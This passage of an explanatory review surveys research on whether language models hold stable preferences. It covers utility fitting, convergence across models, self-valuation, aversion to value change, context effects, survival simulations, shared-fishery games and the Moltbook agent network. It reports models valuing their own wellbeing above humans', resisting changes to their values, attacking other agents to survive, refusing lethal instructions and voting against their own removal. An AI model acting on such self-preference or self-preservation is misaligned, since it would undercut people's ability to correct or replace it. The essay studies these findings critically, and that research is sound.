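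In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put together 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes for the world or the model, such as global poverty falling by 10%, the model receiving a kayak, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B".

A model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, so the researchers asked each question in both orders. A model that answers "A" both times has picked each outcome once, and they counted this as indifference. They usually asked each question ten times because a model's answers can vary. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a procedure to select the most informative pairs rather than asking about all of them.

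They then summarised each model's answers with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve instead of a fixed number. The curve has a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the utility varies from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

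Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.84 when z is 1 and about 0.98 when z is 2.

Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean utility of 1.2, the kayak has 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference between the means is 1, and we divide it by the square root of the summed variances, which is also 1. The language model should therefore choose the fall in poverty Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time. If each variance were 2, we would divide by 2 instead, and the figure would drop to Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

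In practice, software finds the means and variances that best reproduce a model's answers, and the researchers check whether these predict answers left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models also almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, though a group deciding by majority can. Fewer than 1% of their preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular in this way. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

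### Utility convergence

Each language model ends up with a list of 500 mean utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues compared these lists using cosine similarity. To calculate it, we multiply the two models' utilities for each outcome, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squares.) The answer is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Here are three imaginary models and three outcomes:

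| | Global poverty falls | You receive a kayak | An asteroid devastates Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Model C | 0 | 2 | −2 |

For A and B, the products add up to 4 + 0 + 6 = 10, and the lengths are √8 and √14, so the similarity is about 0.94. For A and C, the similarity is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5.

The researchers ordered the real models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. As scores rose, the models' utilities became substantially more similar, even between models from different developers, and varied less among models with similar scores. The researchers call this utility convergence.

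A similarity score doesn't show which outcomes two models agree on. Models A and C score only 0.5, yet both rank the asteroid last. Two models could also score 0.94 and still disagree sharply about a few outcomes, possibly including the future of humanity.

Some of the convergence may also come from models answering more reliably. If two small models had the same underlying preferences but often misread the questions, their measured utilities would differ. Those utilities would converge as the models got better at reading the questions, even if their preferences stayed the same.

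Similar utilities also don't amount to agreement when the outcome is about "you". If two models both give a high utility to "You receive $500,000", each has chosen money for itself, so they have the same type of preference but prefer different outcomes. They agree only if the outcome is the same for everyone, such as a fall in global poverty.

### Why differently trained machines might not converge

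Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models converge because their developers train them on overlapping data. Most large models learn from much the same public text, including web pages and books. A more capable model learns the patterns in that text more thoroughly, including patterns in what people think is good or bad.

If shared data explain utility convergence, it isn't evidence that any mind would reach the same values if it reasoned well enough. Two pupils who learn history from the same textbook will give similar exam answers, and the better they have studied it, the more similar their answers will be, but we can't conclude that a pupil with another textbook would agree with them. Similarly, a machine that learned only from playing games against itself, as AlphaZero did, or from sensor readings in a chemical plant, would never have read that poverty is bad, so utility convergence would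 give us no reason to expect it to develop the same preferences.

One of the researchers' experiments shows how easily training can change preferences. They had a language model simulate groups of American citizens, with backgrounds taken from census data, and recorded how each group voted on pairs of outcomes. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match these votes. Its agreement with the majority on questions it had not seen rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A developer could presumably train a model towards the preferences of a company or a religious sect instead.

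The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may also make models more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers where many would do. When the question called for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". The models that conformed most were assistants from the major companies with a lot of this later training, while models with less of it gave more varied answers. Developers who all reward polite, helpful and harmless answers may also push their models towards similar values, although choosing a tree is not a moral judgment.

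Models can become more like each other without becoming more like people. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the passages that models selected from 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On their measure of agreement, two readers typically scored 0.040, two models from 2024 scored 0.056, and two models from 2026 scored 0.178. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. Both researchers work for Glasp, which makes a highlighting tool. Choosing passages to highlight is also very different from making ethical judgments.

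### The models' own wellbeing

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how much of one good a model would exchange for another. They measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health, and found that the utility of N units closely followed a curve of the form

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where a and b are numbers fitted for each person or AI system. Suppose that a is 0.5 for both a model and a human stranger, while b is 1 for the model and 0.5 for the stranger. One year of the model's own wellbeing then has a utility of 1. The stranger would need about 2.7 years to match it, because 0.5 × ln(2.7) + 0.5 ≈ 1. The model would appear to value itself nearly three times as highly as the stranger.

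By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of many humans, including an average middle-class American. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues call this a degree of selfishness.

These exchange rates can make a mild preference look extreme. In the invented example, if both utilities have a variance of 1, the model would choose a year for itself over a year for the stranger only 64% of the time. It is also unclear what a year in full health would mean for a language model. And a model could value its wellbeing without valuing its survival.

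The "self" in such results may be little more than a name, which would make them weak evidence of an instinct for self-preservation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to associate good things with themselves. In one set of tests, the researchers told each of four models either its real name or a rival's, for example by telling Llama that it was Qwen, and in all four the preference depended on the name given.

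Another test follows up Hendrycks's argument that selection could favour AI systems that spread. The researchers scored each outcome involving AI replication by how closely the new systems resembled the model being tested and how much the outcome helped them multiply. The models' utilities were moderately correlated with these scores, and for some models the correlation was over 50%. The researchers describe this work as preliminary. Even if the preference is real, two models that each want "more AIs like me" have a same-type goal, unless each counts the other as similar enough.

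More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models gave lower utilities to reversals of their stronger preferences. This is relevant to survival if, for a program, surviving means keeping the same goals. But they note that disliking a change on a questionnaire doesn't show that current models actively resist it.

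The newest model in these experiments came out at the end of 2024, and developers have released several generations since. Newer models might be more alike or less so. In *The One-Word Census*, successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist, but Claude's fifth generation reversed the trend.

### The same choices in a news article or a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial details affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and put pages of unrelated computer code before them. The utilities barely changed. However, the researchers did not test whether a model has the same preferences when it is doing a different job.

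In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no particular task. The models could reason briefly before they answered. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices, some about countries and the rest about 50 outcomes similar to those in the earlier study.

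The broad ordering of the 50 outcomes held. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts, on average across the models. Some kinds of outcome moved more than others:

| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank between two contexts | Share of changes that were significant |
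|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human lives saved or extended | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own shutdown, replacement or alteration | 2.7 | 22% |
| Power and resources for AI | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money gained or owed | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events, such as nuclear war | 1.4 | 7% |

Of the five models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where that death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested it only with school essays might conclude that it cared more about its values than about human life, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from news articles alone.

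Exchange rates between outcomes were even less stable. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. With a gap that size, a cure for Alzheimer's disease that was worth twice as much as $1 million in one context could be worth nearly five times as much in another.

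This measure exaggerates some of the shifts, because dividing by a utility close to zero gives a huge number, which a slight change in that utility can double. For one pair in twenty, the ratio changed by a factor of 38 or more on average. The median of 2.47 is much less sensitive to these extreme cases, so it is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to say how much a model values a human life.

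The shifts do not prove that the models' preferences changed, because a model writing a Reddit post may be guessing what a typical Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. Leaving out the task does not solve the problem, because it gave the second most unusual rankings of the five, after the Reddit post. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions without a task, so their exchange rates may apply only to models answering questionnaires.

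### Better outcomes that lose

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that it is too easy to fit utilities to a fixed set of choices. They tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a vaccine that prevents most malaria deaths to a cure for hay fever should also prefer a vaccine that prevents all malaria deaths to that cure. If it doesn't, its preferences are circular, since it presumably prefers the better vaccine to the less effective one.

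The test used 100 outcomes from the earlier study, each written in seven versions from worst to best. The model chose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes. It should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. A model that chose successive versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time would pass. If the fifth figure were 48%, the model would fail, because that is below the fourth.

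Across 16 models and settings, only 59.5% of these sequences passed, and the best score was 80.1%. Yet the models picked the better version 97% of the time when asked to compare two versions of the same outcome directly. So they could usually tell which version was better, but did not always use that knowledge when comparing either version with something else.

The test is strict, since a single dip counts as a failure even if the sequence otherwise rises. Most sequences did rise overall, but small reversals matter if we want to rely on a model's values in a situation nobody has tested.

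Ajayi and colleagues also found no clear tendency for larger models to be more coherent. This table shows the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the middle-sized model did best both with and without it. Reasoning did not help every model family, though. The pass rate of one version of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned first.

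Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reached a different conclusion about capability. They made each of 20 models carry out the tasks it chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Both results could be right. A model might choose consistently between tasks because it has had a lot of practice at them, and still be inconsistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues found the most reversals on those topics, and human writing contains plenty of disagreement about them.

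### Whether preferences work as incentives

We usually expect people to try harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models. The outcomes involved political policies, saving people of various countries or religions, and saving animals of various species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the preferences were highly coherent.

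They then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts into English. The instructions described each task as a competition and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two pieces against each other without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The study included 8,400 such comparisons.

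They also tried other ways of influencing the models, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality:

| Version of the instructions | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks highly | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do especially well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or similar | "You are a skilled essayist", or similar | 61.2% |
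| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, since 51.2% is within the range expected from chance. A direct appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models were able to do better, but even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve their work. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

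Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model. This is convincing for effort on writing tasks, but a preference can affect what someone chooses without affecting how hard they work. A conscientious translator might work equally well for a hospital and a golf club but donate only to the hospital. The models Wang and colleagues tested did act on their choices, for example by avoiding tedious tasks. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and what they refused to do, but had little consistent effect on how well they performed.

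The models also wrote worse when winning would help a harmful cause, so a promised consequence can affect their work, at least when it is one that developers have probably trained them to avoid. None of the outcomes offered concerned the model's own survival, so we can't infer from the experiment whether a model would work harder to avoid deletion. Researchers have, however, tested agents under threat in simulations.

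### Human extinction and planetary survival

No published study seems to have asked models directly whether they want humanity, or life on Earth, to survive. The closest evidence comes from a few outcomes in the studies by Mazeika and colleagues and by Trhlik and colleagues, including the asteroid impact, a nuclear war and a mass extinction. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, models' rankings of world events like these were the most stable, which suggests that their views of the worst disasters don't depend much on what they are writing.

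But these outcomes do not distinguish between the survival of humans, other life and AI systems. An asteroid that devastated the Earth would kill people, destroy forests and wreck data centres, so a model whose only preference was to keep its own computers running would have a reason to rank it low. A mass extinction might not include humans, since the one that killed the dinosaurs happened before humans existed.

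Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely it is that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This is another sign of how alike models' answers can be. These estimates are predictions, however, and don't measure the models' preferences about the outcome.

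Mazeika and colleagues' findings about time don't fill the gap either. They offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum up to five years later. The larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, a reward might be worth 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05n) of its full value after n months. It would lose about 5% in the first month but keep a quarter of its value after five years. If it instead lost 5% of its remaining value every month, it would keep less than 5% after five years. A model with the hyperbolic curve would give more weight to the distant future, but we have no good reason to extend a curve based on choices about money over five years to a thousand years of human history.

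Researchers could easily design a direct test. They could ask a model to choose between three futures: one in which AI systems continue after all life has died out, one in which people continue without AI, and one in which only wild plants and animals remain. They could then replace "AI systems" with the model's own name or a rival's, to see whether it favoured machines in general or itself. They would need to repeat the questions in several contexts, because answers from one context might reflect only what is conventional to write there.

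### From preferences to goals

Even a clear result from such a test would not establish that human survival was a model's goal. On List's definition, an agent acts on its goals in light of its beliefs. A forced choice shows only which of two outcomes a model picks when someone else has thought of both. Suppose that two AI agents each run a flower shop, and both always choose preventing a nuclear war over any other option they are offered. One never thinks about nuclear war unless someone asks, while the other secretly sends its shop's profits to a campaign for disarmament. Their utilities could be identical, but only the second is working to prevent a nuclear war.

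Training text also pushes language models towards humane answers, because nearly everyone in it treats nuclear war as a catastrophe. A model could rank nuclear war last because it has learned what people value, just as it has learned that Paris is the capital of France. An AI system could use that knowledge to protect people or to manipulate them. Final and instrumental goals are also hard to separate, because different goals can produce the same answer. A model might choose human survival for its own sake, because people run the power stations, or because a helpful assistant would give that answer.

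Stated preferences can still matter when people ask models what to do. If a government asked a model to rank ten projects, the model's preferences could decide which ones were funded, even if the model never pursued anything on its own. A model that consistently ranked human survival first would then help protect it. But the ranking might depend on the format requested, such as a briefing paper or a speech.

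## Simulations in which AI agents must survive or share a resource

Simulations come a little closer to real behaviour than questionnaires, in which a language model chooses between two outcomes but faces no consequences. Researchers have models control characters in an artificial world, where the characters can starve, fight or ruin a resource they all depend on.

### Food, sharing and killing on a grid

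In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, a computer model in which simple agents roam a grid looking for sugar. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a similar world of 30 by 30 squares and let language models control the agents. An agent can see only the squares near it, and its energy depends on what it does:

| Action | Change in energy |
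|---|---|
| Stay put | −1 |
| Move one square | −2 |
| Step onto food | +50 |
| Reproduce | −150 |

Agents can also give energy to their neighbours, or kill them and take their energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The instructions explain these rules but do not tell the agents to stay alive.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents rarely ignored food. When GPT-4o-mini agents had plenty of it, they reproduced so readily that their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. In a larger simulation that also allowed sharing and killing, GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked.

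The instructions were less neutral than this suggests. They included each agent's age in "steps survived", a list of its descendants and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". A person given the same information would probably guess that the point was to live long and have offspring.

In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages imply only six trials per model, so 83% means five out of six. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

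An attack here is weaker evidence of selfishness than it looks. An agent that stays put can last about 20 steps on its own energy, or about 40 if it also has the other agent's. If food will arrive after 30 steps and the agents leave each other alone, both will die before it comes. An agent that only wanted somebody to survive would want one of them to have all the energy, though it could do this by giving its own away. It is also unclear whose survival GPT-4o was protecting, since the same model controlled both the killer and the victim.

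### The treasure beyond the poison

Masumori and Ikegami then told agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe. In the other, poison lay across it, and the instructions warned, "if you step on a poison zone, you will die soon". The table shows how often agents complied:

| | Safe path | Poison in the way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
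| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Compliance fell from 100% to 33% in three of the eight models, while three others complied every time, even though this meant walking into the poison. If training gives language models a survival instinct, it was too weak in these last three to override a one-line instruction.

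The refusals might come from a drive to stay alive or from imitation of human writing, which, as Masumori and Ikegami point out, is full of reasoning about survival. For example, a character who reads a warning about deadly poison usually stops.

The agents that refused may instead have recognized that a dead agent can't collect treasure. On the safe path, compliant agents typically moved 14 squares north. With poison in the way, they moved only about seven, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, the agents that refused didn't lose any treasure by refusing. An agent that cared only about the treasure would have had a reason to stay alive and look for another route, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

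Masumori and Ikegami tried one control in the test with two starving agents. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o attacked in one trial out of six, down from five. They take the drop as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a genuine instinct, because the model fought less when told it was playing a game. But the added sentence also changes the kind of story the model is continuing, so imitation would explain the drop equally well. With so few trials, a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with or without the sentence. The researchers leave open whether the agents have goals or are matching patterns.

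Two changes to the poison test would help separate the explanations. Researchers could guarantee that the poison kills an agent only after it has collected the treasure. They could also keep the original rules but describe them in neutral words, for example that red squares take the agent's marker off the board and end its moves.

| | Treasure guaranteed before death | Same rules in neutral words |
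|---|---|---|
| Agent wants to survive | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Agent imitates human stories | Probably still refuses | Refuses less often |
| Agent only wants to finish the task | Crosses | Still refuses |

Another approach is to change the text a model is trained on. *Social Priors* (2026) did this to study cooperation, training copies of a model on prosocial or antisocial text before they managed a shared fishery. Researchers could train some copies on stories in which machines try to survive and others on stories in which machines accept being switched off. If that changed how the copies behaved near the poison, imitation would be the likely cause. Imitation could still be dangerous, because a rescue robot that abandons people in a fire does the same harm whether it wants to live or is copying characters who do.

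### A month at the lake

Other simulations are more like small models of planetary survival. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a resource that renews itself unless they take too much. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to the 100-ton limit. If less than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently.

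Suppose that every agent tries to catch the same amount each month:

| | 10 tons each | 12 tons each | 20 tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the first catch | 50 | 40 | 0 (collapse) |
| Stock in month 2 | 100 | 80 | |
| Left after the second catch | 50 | 20 | |
| Stock in month 3 | 100 | 40 | |
| Left after the third catch | 50 | 0 (collapse) | |
| Each agent's total over 12 months | 120 | 32 | 20 |

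If every agent catches two extra tons a month, each ends up with nearly three quarters less than it could have caught. But a single agent can gain by taking more if the others make up for it. Suppose four agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 20. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the group must catch only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each instead of 10. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 6 tons more than it would have by taking 10 each month, and each of the others catches 4 tons less.

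Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own long-run income. Keeping the lake healthy was therefore an instrumental goal for all five, much as keeping the planet cool would be for Lovelock's machines.

### Who kept the lake alive

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested whether AI agents could preserve a shared resource in fishing, grazing and river pollution scenarios, which all used the same arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, and most of the others never did. When the researchers prevented the stronger models' agents from talking to each other, overuse rose by 22%.

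The researchers also tried telling the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based this line on the question "What if everybody does that?", which resembles Kant's test for false promises. On average, it made the resource last four months longer.

The line also gave the agents the result of the arithmetic, so the improvement doesn't show that they became more moral. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the line from its own version of GovSim because agents should produce that reasoning themselves. Piatti and colleagues likewise attribute most of the failures to an inability to foresee long-term effects, which means an agent can destroy an environment it needs to survive by miscalculating. When models had to choose a catch without any group discussion, they chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and the models that did better on this test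 also preserved the resource for longer.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam repeated the fishing experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake going for 12 months without the extra line. GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month without the line, but lasted all 12 months with it. A careful agent could influence careless ones only if there were still fish in the lake. The lake survived when four DeepSeek agents fished with one GPT-4o-mini agent, but it usually collapsed before the first discussion when the numbers were reversed.

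Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem, with the same underlying arithmetic, in which agents sharing a house had to clear rubbish before it made the place unlivable. GPT-4o-mini and several Llama models that had ruined the lake kept the house habitable for a year. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, which they never did when fishing. Their cooperation evidently depended on the kind of situation described as well as on the stakes.

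AI agents can ruin a lake without copying greedy humans. *Kant-Q* (2026) rebuilt the fishery for simple programs that learn by trial and error and were not trained on any text. When five of them learned independently, their lake lasted one month.

### When the lake cannot feed everyone

Agents in the original GovSim lose their income if the lake collapses, but they don't die. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), an agent starves unless it has seven tons of fish each round from its catch or savings. The paper tests eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

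When fish were plentiful, groups reached the end with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons per round, enough for four agents. None of the groups without laws avoided starvation in that version, and 2.5% of the groups with laws did.

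The agents often proposed laws to expel members, which might have saved the rest, but nearly always voted them down. When Rehm tested two versions of one such law, agents voted for it 8% of the time when the ballot named someone who would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not missed it.

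He also asked agents to vote on their own permanent removal. When fish were plentiful and leaving would help nobody, they accepted removal 4% of the time, compared with 34% in the harshest version. A sentence about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, while one telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

This is better evidence against a fixed drive to survive than the poison test, because a strong drive should not disappear when someone adds a sentence. The agents did favour themselves by default. One Qwen model supported its own proposals 85% of the time when they would expel another agent, but 3% of the time when they would expel the model itself. But wording could reverse this preference, so an agent's instructions may affect whether it tries to keep its place more than anything it learned in training.

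Rehm's agents also did better in another set of 40 runs, in which he gave the group a common store of 100 tons that it could distribute by law. Nobody starved in 11 of these runs, and in 10 of those 11 all five agents stayed. Each agent had the same type of goal, to stay alive, and these goals conflicted much less once there was enough for everyone.

### Cooperation between selfish agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes agents cooperate when each is told to maximise its own points. In one of its games, three players start with one point each and may put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three players share it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5 points, but a player who keeps its point while the other two contribute ends up with 2.

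The researchers tested six models on this game and three similar ones. Played once with no further rules, the newer models almost always chose the selfish option. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation pay. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the groups achieved, where 0% means that everyone acts selfishly and 100% that everyone cooperates:

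| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with access to their detailed past behaviour | 23% |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

In the game with the pot, players could agree that anyone who keeps its point must pay half a point to each of the others. A player who keeps its point while the others contribute then ends up with 1 point instead of 2, so it does better to contribute even if it does not care about the other players.

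The results also bear on the argument that selection favours selfish machines, because they show that selection can favour cooperation between selfish agents when the rules reward it. Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. Cooperation rose to almost 100% with repeated games, mediators or contracts, but the small amount seen without them nearly vanished. Humans would benefit from such rules only if the agents had to bargain with humans too.

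### How a group settles on a word

Agents can also come to agree without negotiating. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game. In each round, the program picks two agents from a group of 24, and each of the two chooses a letter from a list of ten. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its own last five rounds and is not told that it belongs to a group.

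Agents nearly always keep their letter after a match and usually switch to their partner's after an early mismatch. A letter that happens to be slightly more common therefore produces more matches, and more agents adopt it. Eventually the whole group uses it, although nobody proposed it and the rules reward only agreement within pairs. This happened with all four models tested and in groups of up to 200 agents.

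The group can also develop a bias that its members lack at the start. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time and Q 49.2%, which is indistinguishable from an even split. By their third round they chose M about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to the same experiences when the letters were swapped. After two failures, agents that had tried M and then Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had tried Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. Repeated across the group, such differences made the group more likely to settle on M, a bias that testing only new agents would have missed.

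Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. The share of the group these agents had to make up to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. The 2% figure corresponds to one agent in a Llama 3 population of 48. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

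Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models may be reproducing the naming game's known outcome from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models. This is a good answer about the bias, because knowing that groups usually reach agreement wouldn't lead an agent to prefer M. It is less convincing about the agreement itself, because models could have learned in training that players should repeat whatever works.

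Even if the agreement is genuine, it is much weaker than a shared final goal. Suppose everyone uses M and an agent learns that its next partner will use Q. If its only goal is points, it will switch, because matching its partner earns 100 points and failing to match loses 50. If its final goal were for everyone to use M, it might refuse, even though it would end up 150 points worse off. In the experiment, only the agents that researchers had programmed never to change reliably refused to switch.

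AI agents might similarly settle on a rule against harming people because each expected the others to follow it. Such a rule could protect us for a long time, but agents that followed it only to fit in would drop it if enough others did. It is hard to estimate how many that would take from experiments with letters, because models have usually been trained to avoid causing harm but have not been trained to prefer the letter M.

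### What the designer decides

The model's own existence was not at stake in any of these simulations. When a character starves, the program stops using the model to control it, but the model goes on controlling other characters and answering people's questions elsewhere. A model that valued its own survival and understood this would not have needed to avoid the poison to survive.

Designers also choose what agents can do. Masumori and Ikegami let their agents "attack and kill", but gave them no way to plant food or build a shelter. Live communities such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, allow a wider range of behaviour, though researchers have less control over them.

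The designers also set the goals. Piatti and colleagues told each agent to maximise its long-term income, so leaving fish in the lake is no evidence that an agent would want them to survive for their own sake. To test that, they could tell agents that this is their last month and they will never return. An agent that still left half of the fish would be giving up income for a lake it could no longer use. Even then, the model might only be imitating a decent fisherman, because GovSim assigns it the role of "John, a fisherman".

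These experiments also include no people whose lives depend on what the agents do, so they provide almost no evidence about whether machines would want humanity to survive. Researchers could add a village that needs 20 tons of fish a month. To feed it and keep the lake full, the five agents would have to take only 6 tons each instead of 10. If they did so without being told to care about the villagers, and even when the villagers could do nothing for them in return, that would be some evidence of concern for people. The evidence would be stronger if they also did so when the instructions described the villagers in the same dry terms as the fish.

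## What has been observed in live communities of AI agents

In the simulations, researchers chose the world, the rules and the agents' goals. Since January 2026 they have also been able to watch agents that other people set up for their own purposes, mostly on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. If agents tend to develop a common purpose when they meet, we might expect signs of it there.

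### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook at the end of January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts, comment on them, vote them up or down, and gather in topical communities called "submolts". The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools. One file describes each agent's personality, and another, which Moltbook supplies, explains the site and suggests things to post about. About every four hours, the agent reads what is new and decides whether to post. Its owner can also tell it to post something immediately.

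More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports over two million within weeks. But registrations are a poor measure of the community's size. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts owned 1.5 million of the agents, an average of roughly 88 each, and nothing stopped an owner from registering more with a simple script. Most of the agents also seem to have been inactive. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives a total of about 2.6 million agents, but its data up to 8 February include only 38,830 that wrote a post.

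Within days, agents had founded a religion about lobsters, declared humanity obsolete in manifestos, and apparently begun to invent a secret language. News reports presented this as machines forming a society with its own aims.

### How much came from the owners

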